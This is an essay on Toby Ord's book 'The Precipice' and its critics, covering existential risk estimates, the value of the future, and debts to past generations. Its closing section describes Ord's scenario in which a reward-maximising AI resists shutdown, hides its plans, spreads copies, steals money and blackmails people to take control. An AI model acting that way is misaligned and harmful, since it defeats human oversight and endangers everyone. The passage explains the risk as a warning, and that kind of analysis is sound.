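# Toby Ord's "The Precipice": Why Protecting Humanity's Future Matters to Present and Future People

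## The book's argument and the case from present and future people

*The Precipice* (2020) is a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord about the risks that could end human history or permanently ruin it. Ord's earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. He had worked out that his money could do hundreds of times as much good for people in poverty as for himself, so he pledged to give away at least a tenth of his income and founded Giving What We Can, a society for people willing to do the same. He turned to the longterm future when he concluded that the risks to it were as urgent as present suffering and more neglected. In a 2019 talk in London, Ord said that he still gives to global health from his own income, while the book's proceeds go to organizations working on the longterm future.

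Ord argues that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. Farming, science and industry each increased what people could do to the world, and with the first atomic bomb, in 1945, they became able to destroy themselves. Foresight and cooperation have grown slowly over the same period, if at all. Ord takes this diagnosis from the astronomer Carl Sagan, and he calls the dangerous period that began in 1945 the Precipice. His best guess is that the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse was about 1 in 100 during the twentieth century. He puts the risk of losing the longterm future this century at about 1 in 6, and he expects it to rise again in each later century if power keeps growing faster than wisdom. At 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries and a less than 3% chance of lasting twenty. Ord therefore expects the Precipice to end within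 a few centuries, either because humanity reduces the risk or because it loses its longterm future.

Ord's opening example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. The captain had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. He ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the three other submarines in the group, those two officers' consent would have been enough, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis as a whole would have led to nuclear war at between 10% and 50%. He warns that this is not the chance of human extinction, because humanity might well survive such a war.

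### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Ord calls an event an existential catastrophe if it destroys humanity's longterm potential, and he calls the danger of such an event an existential risk. In an interview for *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode on the book, he described this potential as the range of futures that people could still bring about, and measured it by the best of those realistically within reach. Extinction leaves only a future without people. After an unrecoverable collapse, some people survive but cannot rebuild civilization, perhaps because the disaster has wrecked the environment they would need to do so. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilization survives, but under something like a totalitarian regime that can keep itself in power indefinitely. Ord uses "humanity" broadly to include descendants very unlike *Homo sapiens*, even digital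 ones, provided that they could make something as good of the future.

Ord counts a catastrophe as existential only if its damage is permanent, so a huge death toll is not enough. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, yet Europe had recovered by the sixteenth century, as the critic Jim Holt notes in his review of the book for The New York Review of Books (February 2021). Ord excludes new dark ages for the same reason, though they would be terrible.

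The death of 99% of humanity might not meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. Of the seven billion people to whom Ord dedicates the book, seventy million would survive. That is more than the sixty million people in Han China two thousand years ago, and over ten times the peak world population of foragers, from whom every civilization grew. The survivors could rebuild if they kept enough knowledge and a livable climate, but if they could not, it would be an existential catastrophe.

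### The people alive now

Ord gives five reasons for guarding against such events. A catastrophe would be terrible for the people alive when it struck, and it would take away everything that later people might have had. It would also fail to honor what we owe to the past. Running the risk shows a lack of prudence and patience in humanity as a whole. Finally, humanity may be the only intelligent life in the universe. Ord offers these as independent reasons, so a reader who accepts any one of them has a reason to act.

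The simplest reason to prevent an existential catastrophe is the harm it would do to people alive at the time. In nearly every realistic scenario, their lives would be cut short and they would see everything they cared about ruined. Almost any moral view counts that as a disaster. This reason doesn't depend on caring about distant generations, and because Ord puts the risk at 1 in 6 this century, it directly concerns the book's readers and their children.

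Concern for present people gives strong grounds for preventing enormous disasters of every sort, but it does not single out existential catastrophes. For the people alive at the time, a disaster that killed 99% of them would be almost as bad as one that killed everyone, whether or not civilization later recovered. An existential catastrophe could also happen without cutting any lives short. Ord imagines everyone vanishing painlessly at the end of a natural life, with nobody to follow. To explain why permanent disasters deserve special concern, he turns to the people who would come afterwards, and this is the reason that moves him most.

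### The people to come

Humanity is about 200,000 years old. A typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion, enough time for trillions of lives. If people reach other stars, humanity could last much longer. Nearly everyone who could ever live has therefore yet to live, and Ord argues that nearly everything of value also lies ahead, including most of the happiness, but also most of the art, discoveries and just societies. He told the Future of Life Institute that the version of the argument that multiplies a tiny probability by 10 to the power of 30 future people had always seemed to him a bit like a trick.

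Ord argues that people today should care about distant generations, even though those generations will probably be richer and better able to look after themselves, because an existential catastrophe is irrevocable. Later generations can solve most of their own problems, but they can do nothing about a disaster that has already prevented them from existing or left them no way to recover.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, who taught Ord at Oxford, asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. They would be right if only people already alive counted, because the first war kills 99% of them and the second kills only 1% more. Parfit thought the difference between the two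 wars was "very much greater", because killing the last 1% would also end humanity's entire future.

The comparison assumes that the survivors' descendants recover fully. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden accept Parfit's ethics but dispute this assumption. If a war that kills 99% of people leaves the population lower for the rest of history, it already causes much of the loss that Parfit attributes to the death of the final 1%. This weakens the claim that extinction is uniquely bad. It also means that concern for future people is a reason to prevent some disasters that fall outside Ord's definition of existential catastrophe.

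Ord's argument also requires impartiality over time, the view that a person's interests count equally whenever that person lives. He rejects the pure time preference that many economists use, which gives a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1% a year, he points out, an older brother's life would matter more than a younger brother's, even if both were equally long and happy. An event 10,000 years away would also matter far more than the same event 11,000 years away (the rate implies about 21,000 times more), and nobody has that intuition. Ord thinks people neglect the far future because they rarely consider it, and that few would say on reflection that it matters less. He accepts that money is more useful earlier, which accounts for most of an ordinary discount rate, and he gives a future benefit less weight if it may never arrive.

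Whether anything is lost if future people never exist is a separate question. Ord once leaned towards saying no. Holt quotes him admitting that he had sometimes taken comfort in the thought that humanity's destruction might not be bad, since people who never exist cannot suffer. Some philosophers defend a more careful position, the procreation asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. Ord has two replies. *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* quotes the first, which is that on nearly all such views an irrevocable collapse would still be bad, because later people would exist and fare badly, and that most threats of extinction are also threats of collapse. He also appeals to moral uncertainty, since extinction would remove humanity's chance to change its mind.

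A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a gap in this second reply, because survival can also close off choices if it leads to an inescapable dystopia. The reviewer allows that the full calculation may still favor survival, but perhaps only narrowly. Ord's argument from the future therefore holds against collapse and dystopia on most moral views, but to hold against a painless extinction it needs the further premise that good lives, or the achievements they make possible, add value to the world.

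### How much the future weighs

Grant that premise, and the next matter is quantity. Holt works with a simple model. Let every century of civilization have the same value, V, and let the risk of a catastrophe that ends everything stay at 1 in 6 per century. The present century counts in full. The next counts at five-sixths, because there is only that much chance of reaching it, the one after at five-sixths of five-sixths, and so on:

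V × (1 + 5/6 + (5/6)² + …) = 6V

This sum is the expected value of the future, with each century's value multiplied by the chance of reaching it. Holt then supposes that some action permanently halves the risk to 1 in 12, which doubles the expected value to 12V. If people removed all human-made risk, say by giving up every dangerous technology, only natural risk would remain. Ord puts that at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would make the expected value 10,000V.

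Holt concludes from this that there is no point "short of bankruptcy" at which the sacrifices would stop, because each reduction in risk lengthens the expected future and so makes the next reduction more valuable. In his view, we would become "moral slaves" to people who might live millions of years from now. Many philosophers take unlimited demands as a sign that a theory is wrong.

The result depends heavily on the phrase "for good." Few actions can halve a risk in every century to come. Suppose instead that people halve it in this century alone, and that it returns to 1 in 6 afterwards. The chance of reaching the next century rises from 10/12 to 11/12, and whoever reaches it still faces a future worth 6V:

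V + (11/12 × 6V) = 6.5V

The gain is half a century's worth of value. Eliminating this century's risk would gain only V, the value of everything good in a hundred years of human life. That is a great deal by ordinary standards, but far less than the astronomical value that people associate with the longterm future.

The case from the future is overwhelming only if the Precipice is temporary. If the risk drops to 1 in 10,000 per century once this century ends, whoever survives has a future worth 10,000V. Halving this century's risk then adds one-twelfth of that, or about 833V, which is more than 1,600 times what it added under the earlier assumption.

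Ord has known this for years. In the abstract of *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014), he reported that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk is "large, but not overwhelming." The book's appendix on the value of protecting humanity builds on such a model. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he explained that he prefers to start from the simple version because skeptics would rightly distrust a model that assumed from the outset that risk will fall. He said the value becomes overwhelming once one allows for a risky present and a safer future. He also described the pattern behind Holt's objection, a year before Holt's review, when he said that an action that halves the risk in every century is worth more the lower the risk already is.

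The philosopher David Thorstad turned these observations into a criticism in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He uses Ord's model but starts the sum one century later than Holt does, so a constant risk of 1 in 6 gives 5V instead of 6V. The gains are the same. Thorstad proves that cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth exactly *f* × V, whatever the level of risk. Halving a risk of 20% is worth no more than halving a risk of 2%, because the higher risk also shortens the future being saved. He then assumes that later centuries are more valuable than this one. If value grows in proportion to the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of a 20% risk gains about 4.5V, while removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk gains nearly 50,000V. In all these models, a higher risk makes the work of reducing it less important, or at best changes nothing, although people who think the danger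 is high usually take that as a reason to consider the work more important. Because high risk itself acts as a discount rate, Thorstad thinks that critics of longtermism don't need to rely on pure time preference.

The force of Holt's objection therefore depends on the level of risk in later centuries. For measures that affect only the present century, the returns do not accelerate. Each percentage point of risk removed is worth the same as the last but is likely to be harder to remove, so there is a natural place to stop. If the risk stays at 1 in 6, a percentage point is worth only 0.06V and the demands are moderate. If it soon falls to 1 in 10,000, a percentage point is worth 100V, a hundred centuries of human life, and almost any sacrifice would pass the test. The assumption that risk will soon fall therefore strengthens the case from the future but also revives the worry about excessive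 demands.

Ord gives a fairly brief moral answer to that worry. He writes that safeguarding humanity should be a central priority, but that it is not the world's only issue and people need not drop everything else they hold dear. He gives no formula for where the duty ends. This matters little at present, because he estimates that the world spends less on preventing its own technological destruction than on ice cream, and Holt himself calls Ord's practical proposals reasonable and not terribly expensive.

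### Whether the danger will pass

The weight of the future therefore depends on how likely humanity is to survive. Ord thinks humanity will probably come through the Precipice, partly because almost all of today's risk comes from human action, which can also reduce it. The fossil record and the 2,000 centuries humanity has already survived show that natural risk is low. Ord's goal is existential security, a state in which institutions and norms keep risk low. Humanity could not have built such institutions five centuries ago, when Europe and the Americas had barely made contact, but a connected world can at least try.

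He also thinks the risk could keep falling, in which case humanity might never suffer an existential catastrophe. A constant risk of one in a million per century would still lead to one after about a million centuries, on average. But if the risk began at 1 in 10,000 and fell by 1% of its value each century, the total risk over the whole future would be only about 1%.

These reasons suggest that the risk can fall, but Thorstad objects that they do not show that it will, or that it will fall far enough and soon enough. Going from 1 in 6 to 1 in 10,000 means cutting the risk by a factor of nearly 1,700. Thorstad calls Ord's appeal to growing wisdom "thin on details", and the mechanisms one can suggest look too weak to produce such a drop. If nations united, a government that now cares for 5% of the world's people would care for all of them, but existential risk would then matter at most twenty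 times as much to it. More patient political systems might help, though voters may reject a government much more patient than they are. Thorstad also considers settling other planets, which would protect people against asteroids but hardly against an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI that could follow them there. He does not discuss whether advanced AI might itself come to manage the other risks, which he considers too large a subject for the paper.

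How soon the risk falls matters as much as how far it falls. If the risk per century is Ord's 1 in 6 during the Precipice and 1 in 10,000 afterwards, halving this century's risk gains 833V if the Precipice lasts one century, about 400V if it lasts five, 27V if it lasts twenty, and 0.6V if it lasts fifty. A very long Precipice weakens the argument almost as much as a permanent one, because humanity would be unlikely to survive to the end of it whatever people did today. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving Saturday, while the second would do better to enjoy the time left.

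Thorstad has shown that the fall in risk is unproven, but he hasn't shown that it is unlikely. The argument can also work without much confidence that risk will fall. Someone who gives a quick and lasting fall only a 10% chance, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 1 in 6 per century forever, should still value halving this century's risk at about 84V. At a 1% chance, the figure is about 9V. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be* reaches a similar view with a more elaborate version of the model. It finds vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which relies on many assumptions, and the answer depends on how much one believes them.

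What people do also partly determines whether the danger passes. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some work on existential risk improves humanity's general ability to understand and manage such threats, beyond dealing with current ones. In the model, raising the chance of a quick and lasting fall in risk by one percentage point is worth about 83V, while halving this century's risk in a world where the danger never passes is worth 0.5V.

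## The case from the past, from humanity's character and from its place in the universe

The strength of the case from the future depends on estimates of how long humanity will last and how safe it will become. Ord's three remaining reasons depend much less on such estimates. They concern what people alive today owe to the dead, what kind of agent humanity is, and what the universe would lose without it. Ord spends only a few pages on them, and other philosophers have since done much of the testing.

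### What the living owe the dead

Ord sees human history as teamwork. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves* (2020), a piece for the online magazine Edge, he said that a single human on the savanna was not very remarkable compared with a lion or a gazelle. Humans stood out because they could cooperate, especially across time. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, and each generation has made small innovations and taught them to its children.

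Ord finds several reasons in humanity's past for protecting its future. Past generations began projects too big for any one generation, such as ending war, building a just world and understanding the universe, and an existential catastrophe would leave them unfinished. The living have also inherited language, mathematics and medicine from people to whom they can give nothing back, so they can meet their obligation only by passing this inheritance on. Past generations also committed terrible wrongs, which can be acknowledged and made right only if humanity survives. *The Long Reflection* (2020), an extract from the book published in Root Quarterly, presents today's struggles against injustice as a continuation of what the noblest of our ancestors began.

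The idea of a partnership between generations comes from Edmund Burke, the politician and writer who attacked the French Revolution in 1790. Burke called society a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn, because its aims take many generations to achieve. But he was defending the inherited institutions of particular countries, so it is not obvious that the idea extends to humanity as a whole. Richard Dees (2023), in *A Partnership for the Ages*, defends a less conservative version of Burke's view but still limits it to nations. He writes that Americans today do not belong to the same society as the peoples who lived on the same land in 1450, and that modern Italy has only a loose connection with ancient Rome.

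Burke also wrote of a larger contract, calling that of each state "but a clause in the great primeval contract of eternal society" in a passage that opens For Our Posterity's blog post *burkean longtermism*. But that larger contract is a sacred order joining the visible world to an invisible one, and Ord needs a joint project of human beings. The inheritance itself supports Ord better, because farming, mathematics and the eradication of smallpox are not the legacy of any one nation. Even someone who feels loyal only to a national partnership has a reason to prevent human extinction, because it would end that partnership too.

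Thomas Paine, Burke's opponent, thought the idea was confused. He wrote in 1791 that the dead and the unborn were "two nonentities" and that neither could have obligations to the other. Dees answers with ordinary cases. Most people think a family harms a grandmother's interests if they bury her away from her husband of 55 years when she had asked to lie beside him. They also think Adam Smith let David Hume down by failing to publish Hume's *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion* after Hume's death. Living people have interests in what happens after they die, and Dees holds that these interests still matter to some degree after death.

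He does not give them much force. He argues that later generations need not follow a tradition, but should weigh what they would lose before they abandon it, and should not simply let it lapse. A humanity that destroyed itself through accident or neglect would fail even this weak duty, since it would have ended every tradition at once without deciding to.

The other difficulty is that nobody asked for the inheritance, and an unrequested gift does not usually create a debt. Dees agrees that the generations never made a contract and could not enforce one. He relies instead on reciprocity, the principle that a generation may expect of others only what it is willing to do itself. People who think their predecessors should have left them a habitable world must therefore leave one to their successors. This fits Ord's idea of passing the inheritance on, but here the living owe the duty to their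 successors rather than to the dead, who mainly provide the standard for it.

### Whether extinction would wrong the dead

Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard (2019), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, make the stronger claim that extinction would wrong the dead themselves. They are answering philosophers who think an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. If everyone alive agreed to bring about human extinction, no living person would object and no future person would exist to complain. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the act would still wrong people in the past who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

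In their main example, Jeff needs a liver transplant through no fault of his own. A stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, although he has no duty to do so and it shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Most people would say that Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard derive a general principle from such cases. If someone reasonably makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, so that another person can achieve a greater good, that person wrongs the giver by failing to pursue it.

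Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that nobody can betray a trust without a prior agreement. If she gave her neighbors a million dollars hoping they would start a college fund for their children, and they spent it on a new kitchen, she thinks they would have betrayed no trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, think the neighbors would have betrayed a trust but may be able to justify it, since saving the money would have meant a sacrifice of their own. They say the neighbors should be judged by whether they took account of the reasons the gift gave them, and that the giver's wishes have no authority in themselves.

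Finneron-Burns also thinks the argument assumes what it should prove, that existing can benefit future people. If it cannot, their absence does not reduce the value of anyone's sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard admit the assumption but think most of their opponents can accept it. These opponents deny that anyone has a duty to create happy people, but they can still agree that a good life is good for the person who lives it. Kaczmarek and Beard also point to the gratitude people feel towards Vasili Arkhipov, the officer on B-59. A nuclear war in 1962 would have changed who met and had children, so most people alive today would never have been born. Arkhipov did not make them better off than they would otherwise have been, because they would not have existed. If their gratitude makes sense, he must still have done something good for them.

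Kaczmarek and Beard show that the dead could have a complaint, but their argument covers only part of Ord's case. Their principle applies to people who made great voluntary sacrifices for others, whereas much of what humanity has inherited came from people who worked for wages, for their own families or because they were forced to. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that nobody can oblige another person to make a greater sacrifice than the original giver made. That limit protects their argument from Holt's objection about moral slavery, but it also means that the past gives us a much weaker reason to protect humanity than the one Ord finds in the future.

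### Unfinished projects and past wrongs

The unfinished projects may matter even if the living owe the dead nothing. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) is skeptical of debts to the past and starts instead from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's 1978 remark that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon." Knutzen separates activities that are worth continuing from those that are worth completing. Art has no end point, and Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux cave that artists had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Knutzen compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory even though they don't live to see it.

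On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would stop the race, even if further discoveries made nobody happier and adding happy people to the world did not make it better. The case from the future relies on a premise about the value of new lives, but someone who rejects that premise can still accept this case.

Knutzen considers the worry that such progress might be pointless if it did not improve anyone's life. For example, people could form a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but they would have no reason to do so if nobody saw it or enjoyed taking part. Knutzen replies that science is different because people value understanding nature for its own sake and find meaning in contributing to it. If humanity ever completed its great projects, this reason would no longer count against extinction. Knutzen accepts this, since extinction can be bad for several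 reasons.

Knutzen rejects Ord's point about past wrongs, arguing that justice concerns how people should live together if there are going to be people. Ensuring that nobody goes hungry is a reason to run a society well, but not a reason to keep the human species going, and Knutzen thinks the same is true of making amends.

The two cases differ because if humanity ends, the hungry people of the future will never exist, so nobody goes without food. The victims of past wrongs have already existed, and if the dead can have claims, those claims don't depend on there being a future. A man who owes compensation has some reason not to drink himself to death before he pays it. But this would justify keeping humanity going only until it had made amends.

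### Humanity as a single agent

Ord also treats all the generations of humanity as a single agent with its own character. Relative to the lifespan of a typical species, humanity is in its adolescence, "just old enough to be getting ourselves in trouble." On that scale, he told Edge, a four-year election cycle is like the next four hours of a person's life, and a visionary politician who thinks three elections ahead is planning for half a day. A teenager who risked the rest of his life for the sake of the next few hours would be imprudent and impatient, and Ord says the same of humanity. He calls such traits civilizational virtues and vices. In a 2020 interview quoted in the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Ethics of existential risk*, he accused humanity of "a staggering deficiency of patience, prudence, and wisdom."

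If humanity owes this kind of prudence to anyone, it owes it to itself. A reckless teenager mainly harms the adult he will become. In Ord's comparison, later generations are that adult, whereas in the case from the future they are other people with claims on the present.

Ord leaves open how literally to take this. He says we could treat civilizational virtues as having fundamental moral importance, or just use them to find humanity's weaknesses and suggest remedies. The choice matters because he offers the five reasons as independent. If the virtues only help us find weaknesses, they add no new reason to prevent a catastrophe. Patience, for example, would be valuable only because the future is valuable, which the case from the future already claims. For humanity's character to count separately, its virtues must matter in themselves, and humanity must be the kind of thing that can have them.

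In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Anders Sandberg (2025) asks whether a civilization can have virtues. Philosophers disagree about what a group virtue would be. On the "summative" view, a group has a virtue if most of its members have it. Other philosophers think that some virtues belong only to the group. Sandberg's clearest example is science. Individual researchers are biased and make mistakes, but the scientific community can be more reliable than its members because it has routines for removing errors.

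Sandberg finds other traits that no individual could have. No one person can wipe out a species, so only a society can have the virtue of sparing species from extinction. Patience is also different for a civilization. A person's patience is relative to a single lifetime, but a patient civilization might leave coal in the ground for people born centuries later, even if that left everyone now living somewhat worse off. A civilization of patient people could therefore still be impatient if its institutions rewarded quick returns.

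Good results alone may not make a group virtuous. People trading in a market can make a whole society richer while each pursues private gain. On one account that Sandberg considers, a group is virtuous if it reliably behaves well, so the market would count as virtuous. The philosopher Miranda Fricker's stricter account requires the members to commit themselves to the good end because it is good, which the traders do not do. Similarly, Sandberg does not think that two sides show the virtue of peacefulness if they avoid war only because each could destroy the other. By the stricter standard, humanity could survive the Precipice without having become any more virtuous.

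Sandberg also answers the objection that humanity has no choices to make. The nineteenth-century writer Winwood Reade thought that individuals were free but that the species was "the offspring of necessity." Similarly, the molecules of a gas collide unpredictably, but its pressure follows simple laws. Sandberg replies, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that history depends on ideas, which nobody can predict before someone has them. Small groups can also change the whole system. In 1944, one conference at Bretton Woods set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency.

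Sandberg is much less sure that humanity can act as one agent today. An autonomous agent controls what it does by reflecting on its reasons, and a world of rival states has little control of that kind. Humanity has managed it occasionally, as with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty to protect the ozone layer. Sandberg concludes that humanity has little autonomy but may be slowly gaining it. Ord can still fairly criticize humanity for imprudence, because virtues come in degrees. Calling a baby imprudent would be premature, but humanity is more like an adolescent, who has some self-control and could have more. Sandberg thinks humanity should start developing these virtues now, by improving its institutions step by step, because it will need them while the danger lasts.

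Sandberg's agent is also narrower than Ord's. Sandberg means a civilization held together by institutions, whereas Ord's includes everyone who ever lives. Stone Age foragers and people a million years from now cannot deliberate together or make joint commitments. Ord could adopt the narrower agent without losing much, because a civilization that persists through time can be reckless with its own future. Even so, Sandberg has shown only that humanity could have virtues and vices of its own, not that these matter apart from their effects on people. Until someone defends that further claim, the diagnostic reading is safer.

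### Alone in the universe

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit wrote that humans may be the only rational beings in the universe. If so, Ord argues, humanity is "the only chance ever to shape the universe toward what is right." Other animals can suffer and flourish, but as far as anyone knows, only humans can consider what would be better and act on it. Only they could protect the rest of life or carry it elsewhere. Ord told Edge that travelers who could cross seven light-years at a time could reach almost every star in the galaxy. Without humanity, the universe might also never contain anyone who understood it. Some of this responsibility is to other living things, which would benefit from protection. The rest is a responsibility for something valuable and isn't owed to anyone in particular.

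Ord has helped to estimate the probability that humanity is alone. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), he, Sandberg and the engineer Eric Drexler examined why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations even though there are so many stars. People usually estimate the number of civilizations with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of other factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins. They tend to use a single best guess for each factor, which the paper showed is misleading when the guesses are very uncertain.

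They illustrated the point with a simplified case. Suppose that a civilization arises around a star only if nine conditions hold, and that the best guess for the probability of each is 1 in 10. The chance per star is then one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations and almost certainly has at least one. Suppose instead that each of the nine probabilities could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The average is still 100 civilizations, because high values can produce thousands of them, but a few very low values can leave the galaxy empty, and the chance of that rises to about 21%.

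The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how easily life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate that, given the failure to find anyone so far, there is a 53% to 99.6% chance that humanity is alone in our galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. The ranges are wide because it is unclear how likely astronomers were to notice another civilization if one existed. The galactic figure may matter more in practice, since a civilization billions of light-years away could hardly take over humanity's work here.

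Being alone in the universe would not change humanity's intrinsic value, but it could make humanity more significant. The philosopher Guy Kahane draws this distinction in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014). A happy life is worth just as much to the person living it whether or not other galaxies contain happy people. Significance, however, depends on how much else of value exists. Kahane argues that the size of the universe does not make people insignificant, because empty space has no value to compete with theirs. If the universe is full of intelligent life, humanity is a small part of what matters in it. If humanity is alone, it may have immense cosmic significance, though Kahane thinks nobody can yet tell.

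Ord can reply that rarity makes humanity harder to replace. The last copy of a book is no better written than the others were, but destroying it destroys the work. Being alone similarly strengthens the case for protecting some of what humanity could achieve. If nobody else exists and humanity goes extinct, the universe will never be understood, but if there are other civilizations, one of them might understand it. Being alone adds little to the case based on happiness, because losing a trillion happy lives would be just as bad in a crowded universe, unless others would have used the same worlds to live equally well.

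A replacement might also evolve on Earth in the time the planet has left. How likely this is depends on why intelligent life is rare. If the hard part was getting life started, Earth has already passed it, and another intelligent species might follow. A replacement would be much less likely if the hard part was the step from animals to beings who can reason about what is right.

If humanity is alone, its bad behavior would also matter more. Ord suggests that humanity's treatment of animals may show a lack of compassion. A cruel civilization that spread across an empty galaxy would meet nobody able to stop it, and if its cruelty became permanent, that could count as an existential catastrophe. If humanity is the only species that can improve the universe, it has reason both to survive and to become fit for that task before it spreads.

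## Why Ord ranks unaligned AI as the largest risk

Ord's five reasons apply to any existential catastrophe, whatever causes it. To work out which dangers deserve the most attention, he estimated how likely each one is to destroy humanity's longterm potential over the next hundred years. These are his figures from 2020:

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
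| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
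| **All risks** | **1 in 6** |

Humanity's long survival shows that the natural risks are small. If they had added up to 1 in 100 per century, humanity's chance of lasting 2,000 centuries would have been about two in a billion. At 1 in 10,000 per century, the chance is about 82%. Ord excludes naturally arising pandemics from this group because air travel and other changes in how people live make the long record a poorer guide to them. No comparable record exists for technologies that people have had for less than a century or have yet to build, so the risk figures for those are Ord's own judgments.

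The "other" human-made risks are lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, radical scientific experiments and aliens, an odd fit for this category. The unforeseen risks are those nobody has thought of yet. Ord considers each group at least twenty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

AI accounts for about half of the total. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each:

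9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × … ≈ 0.82

The dots stand for the smaller risks, which barely change the result. The calculation gives about an 18% chance of a catastrophe, close to Ord's rounded total of 1 in 6. Without the 9/10 for AI, it drops to about 9%.

Ord warns that his figures give only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower." An error that large could change which risk ranks first. If the risk from AI were 1 in 30, it would be no greater than the risk from engineered pandemics, and the total would fall to about 12%. If it were 3 in 10, the total would rise to about 36%. Nuclear war and climate change would still rank below AI after any adjustment of that size. Ord also assumes that people will take the risks seriously and act on them. If they carried on as usual, he thinks the total would be about twice as high.

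### How Ord arrives at 1 in 10

Ord starts from AI researchers' overall view, which he takes to be about a 1 in 2 chance that within the coming century someone will build AI able to outperform people at almost every task. His final estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from unaligned AI therefore implies a 1 in 5 chance that such AI, once built, leads to an existential catastrophe.

Ord draws on a 2016 survey of leading researchers for the even chance. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the answer depended heavily on the wording. When other participants were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the average date for a 50% chance was 2138, beyond Ord's hundred years.

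The survey gives less support to Ord's 1 in 5 estimate. Half the respondents put the chance that the long-term impact of such AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" at 5% or more. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, Ord asks in how many other fields a typical leading researcher would see a 1 in 20 chance that achieving the field's ultimate goal would lead to such an outcome. But a 5% chance would make the overall risk only 1 in 40, slightly below that of engineered pandemics. Ord's 1 in 5 is four times as high as 5%, so it depends on his own argument about what such AI would do.

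### How AI could take control

Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, control their own future because of their mental abilities. If researchers built AI that surpassed people in almost every domain, humans would lose that advantage and need another way to stay in control.

One way would be to give the AI human values. When Ord was writing, a leading approach to general AI relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it the most reward. Designers can write the reward rule themselves or have the system learn it from human behavior. Ord thinks neither method is good enough. Human values are too complex and subtle to write down, and nobody yet knows how to infer them fully from what people do. People also disagree and change their minds. The AI would end up with a flawed copy of human values, and the more capable it was, the more damage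 the flaws could do. Some developers would instead be aiming for profit or victory in war.

A sufficiently intelligent system that maximized its reward would have a reason to stop people from correcting the flaws, because it would get less reward if someone switched it off or changed the rule. It would have this reason even without fear or an urge to survive. Money and computing power would also help it get more reward, and since people would interfere if they knew its plans, it would do best to hide them until nobody could stop it.

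Such a system could take over without robots. Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan won power by using words to get other people to fight for them, and an AI could do the same. In one possible route he sketches, the AI hides thousands of copies of itself on the internet, takes over millions of poorly protected computers and steals money from their owners' bank accounts. It then gets people to help by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. Human criminals have already done all of this. Finally, the AI increases its power, perhaps by designing new weapons or manipulating world leaders. Ord offers this route as a lower bound, since a more intelligent system might find better ones. The takeover would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, as long as humanity lost control of its future for good.

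Ord calls the case for risk from unaligned AI "clearly speculative," but argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one, such as the risk from asteroids. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) lists the main unknowns: what form powerful AI will take, when it will arrive, how quickly it will advance and how its values may differ from ours. This uncertainty makes a very low estimate hard to justify, but it also makes it hard to defend Ord's 1 in 10 over an estimate several times lower.

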